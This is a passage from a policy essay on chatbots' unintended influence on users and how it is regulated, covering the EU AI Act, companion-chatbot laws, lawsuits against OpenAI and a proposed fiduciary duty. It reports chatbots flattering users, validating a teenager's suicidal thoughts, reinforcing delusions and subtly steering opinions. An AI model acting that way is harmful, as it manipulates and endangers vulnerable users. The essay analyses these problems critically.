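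OpenAI wants models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but these can conflict. Many voters believe that tax cuts pay for themselves, though most academic economists reject the idea. A reply that gave it half the space would reflect its public support but mislead users about the evidence. Avoiding the subject doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is itself a kind of agenda, because it favours the status quo.

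A deeper objection is that reticence is also a political position. An essay in Lawfare compares Claude's reluctance to take sides with the political liberalism of John Rawls, a philosopher who sought principles that citizens with very different worldviews could all accept. Many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony above individual autonomy, and their adherents may not see a chatbot that leaves every decision to the individual as neutral. Anthropic concedes that its framework isn't fully neutral. The objection is fair, but it doesn't point to a better default, because a chatbot that promoted one of those traditions to everyone would be harder to defend.

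Another essay in Lawfare objects that the word "constitution" borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product. Anthropic wrote the document and can rewrite it, and users have no vote. The same is true of OpenAI's Model Spec, although OpenAI invites public comments, so rules that a company can't change on its own have to come from the law.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them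 or someone else. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or have that effect" matter most for unintended influence, because they mean a company can't escape the ban by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that the harm need not be intended. Both are in some tension with the word "purposefully", which describes the technique. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 take a broad view and include systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or from people's feedback without any human planning it.

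The harm threshold excludes most of the effects that researchers have measured. Suppose the council-letter assistant has a hidden slant that makes its users half a point more favourable to parking charges. The technique is arguably deceptive, and some users arguably sign letters they wouldn't otherwise have signed. But the ban wouldn't apply, because a letter slightly more favourable to parking charges does no significant harm. Nor would it apply to a chatbot that leaves people feeling two points less cranky. The ban is much more likely to cover a companion chatbot that encourages a delusional user to stop taking medication, though a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique and that the technique caused the user's decision.

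The ban also covers harm to "another person", so in principle it could protect the other party in a quarrel, though one unsent apology is unlikely to qualify. The ban is also poorly suited to small shifts across millions of users, because it depends on decisions and significant harm, and homogenization may involve neither.

A designer in the EU therefore has to check whether the product might cause serious harm through hidden or manipulative means, including unintended ones, and keep a record of the check. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban again covers both purpose and effect, with the same harm threshold, so products aimed at teenagers or lonely people deserve a closer check.

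The Act's disclosure duty, in Article 50, is easier to meet. Under the Act's timetable, it has applied to chatbots since August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious from the context. The duty applies whatever the provider intends, but it doesn't cover how the system affects users. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" made no detectable difference to a flattering chatbot's influence, so a company can comply fully without reducing that influence.

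### Rules for companion chatbots

California, New York and China have written rules for chatbots that people use for companionship. The details below for China come from the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed in December 2025, so companies operating there should check them against the text in force.

| Rule | What a designer must do | Does it reach unintended influence? |
|---|---|---|
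| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human; follow a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm; remind users known to be minors at least every three hours to take a break | Barely, through the reminders and the crisis protocol |
| New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services; state that the chatbot isn't human at the start and at least every three hours | Barely, for the same reason |
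| China's draft measures on human-like AI services | Avoid making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal; watch for dependence and extreme emotions, and step in; suggest a break after two hours | Partly, because the duty to watch for dependence applies whatever the goal was |

The American laws require the company to act in a crisis, whatever caused it, and this may well save lives. But they barely address beliefs or self-image. The three-hour reminders also won't appear in most conversations, since few companion users chat for even an hour at a time.

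The Chinese draft comes closest to regulating influence itself. It bans harmful design goals, but a company could truthfully say that it never set out to make anyone dependent. That defence doesn't work against the draft's duty to monitor users for extreme emotions and dependence. However, a provider can detect these only by analysing people's most private conversations. This creates the same risk that Poonsiriwong and colleagues raised about their animated dog, that a monitor will learn who is easiest to steer, but on a much larger scale.

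None of these rules would cover the council-letter assistant, which nobody uses for companionship. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and ChatGPT arguably does both for some people.

OpenAI's own standards go further for teenagers. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to encouraging offline relationships. A chatbot that encourages a fifteen-year-old to go back to a friend after a quarrel would do more to preserve the friendship than one that displays a reminder every three hours that it is software.

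### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may set standards that legislators haven't. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI designed it defectively and failed to warn users of the risks. Later suits by users and other families allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions. US state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, to recognise signs of distress more accurately and point people to crisis services when appropriate.

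The Raine suit concerns what a company tells users as well as what its model does. If such suits succeed, developers will need evidence that they looked for these risks and warned people about them. That would favour companies that run proper trials, but it could also discourage testing, because plaintiffs could use any finding of unwanted influence as evidence against the company. Regulators could counter this by treating failure to test as worse than a bad result that the company acted on.

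### Should a chatbot owe its users loyalty?

Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers often have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests and not exploit their clients' trust for their own gain. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes the same standard for conversational AI. Erickson argues that the law imposes such duties where one side knows much more than the other and could take advantage of that. Chatbots have a lot of information about their users, and companies design them to come across as attentive advisers. Erickson concludes that a company that wants its product to have an adviser's influence should accept the same duty.

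On Erickson's account, a chatbot recommending small-business loans would have to disclose that its maker takes money from payday lenders. If a conflict of interest were serious enough, the chatbot would decline to answer and explain why. It would also admit uncertainty on complex questions and gently challenge users' impulses. The company could still try to keep users engaged, but only where this didn't conflict with users' interests, and it would adjust the chatbot's behaviour when a user showed signs of psychological distress.

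The most likely objection is that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that hammers don't give personal advice on every part of life, and that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot. The second point seems sufficient by itself, since a court could fine a company but not a language model.

Others may say that the standard is unworkable or would hold back the technology. Erickson answers that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, yet they manage. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor sees one patient at a time and can ask questions, examine them and follow up, while a chatbot usually has only what the user typed. Erickson also doesn't say how far "best interest" should vary between countries such as India and Germany, which the maker of a global product would need to know.

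A chatbot devoted to users' best interests might limit their freedom, for example by refusing to discuss vaping. Erickson thinks it should provide the information and mention the risks, as a trusted adviser would, and refuse only egregious requests. Where to draw the line would depend on how severe, likely and sudden the harm would be, and whether it would affect anyone else.

Even if one accepts all these replies, a fiduciary duty is an imperfect fit for unintended influence. The duty of loyalty mainly addresses conflicts of interest, and the influence in most of the experiments didn't come from one. Erickson says that a fiduciary may make honest mistakes, so a company acting in good faith might be excused if its chatbot's personality unintentionally influences users. The duty would need to require companies to test for such effects, much as a doctor must look out for side effects.

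A duty of loyalty could also make sycophancy worse. A lawyer is supposed to take the client's side, and a chatbot that did the same in a user's quarrel with a friend would be doing what sycophantic chatbots already do. The user's real interest usually lies in keeping the friendship, and a good adviser would say so. But when the user would be better off never apologising, the duty would favour the user over the friend, unless the law also made the company responsible to people who don't use its chatbot.
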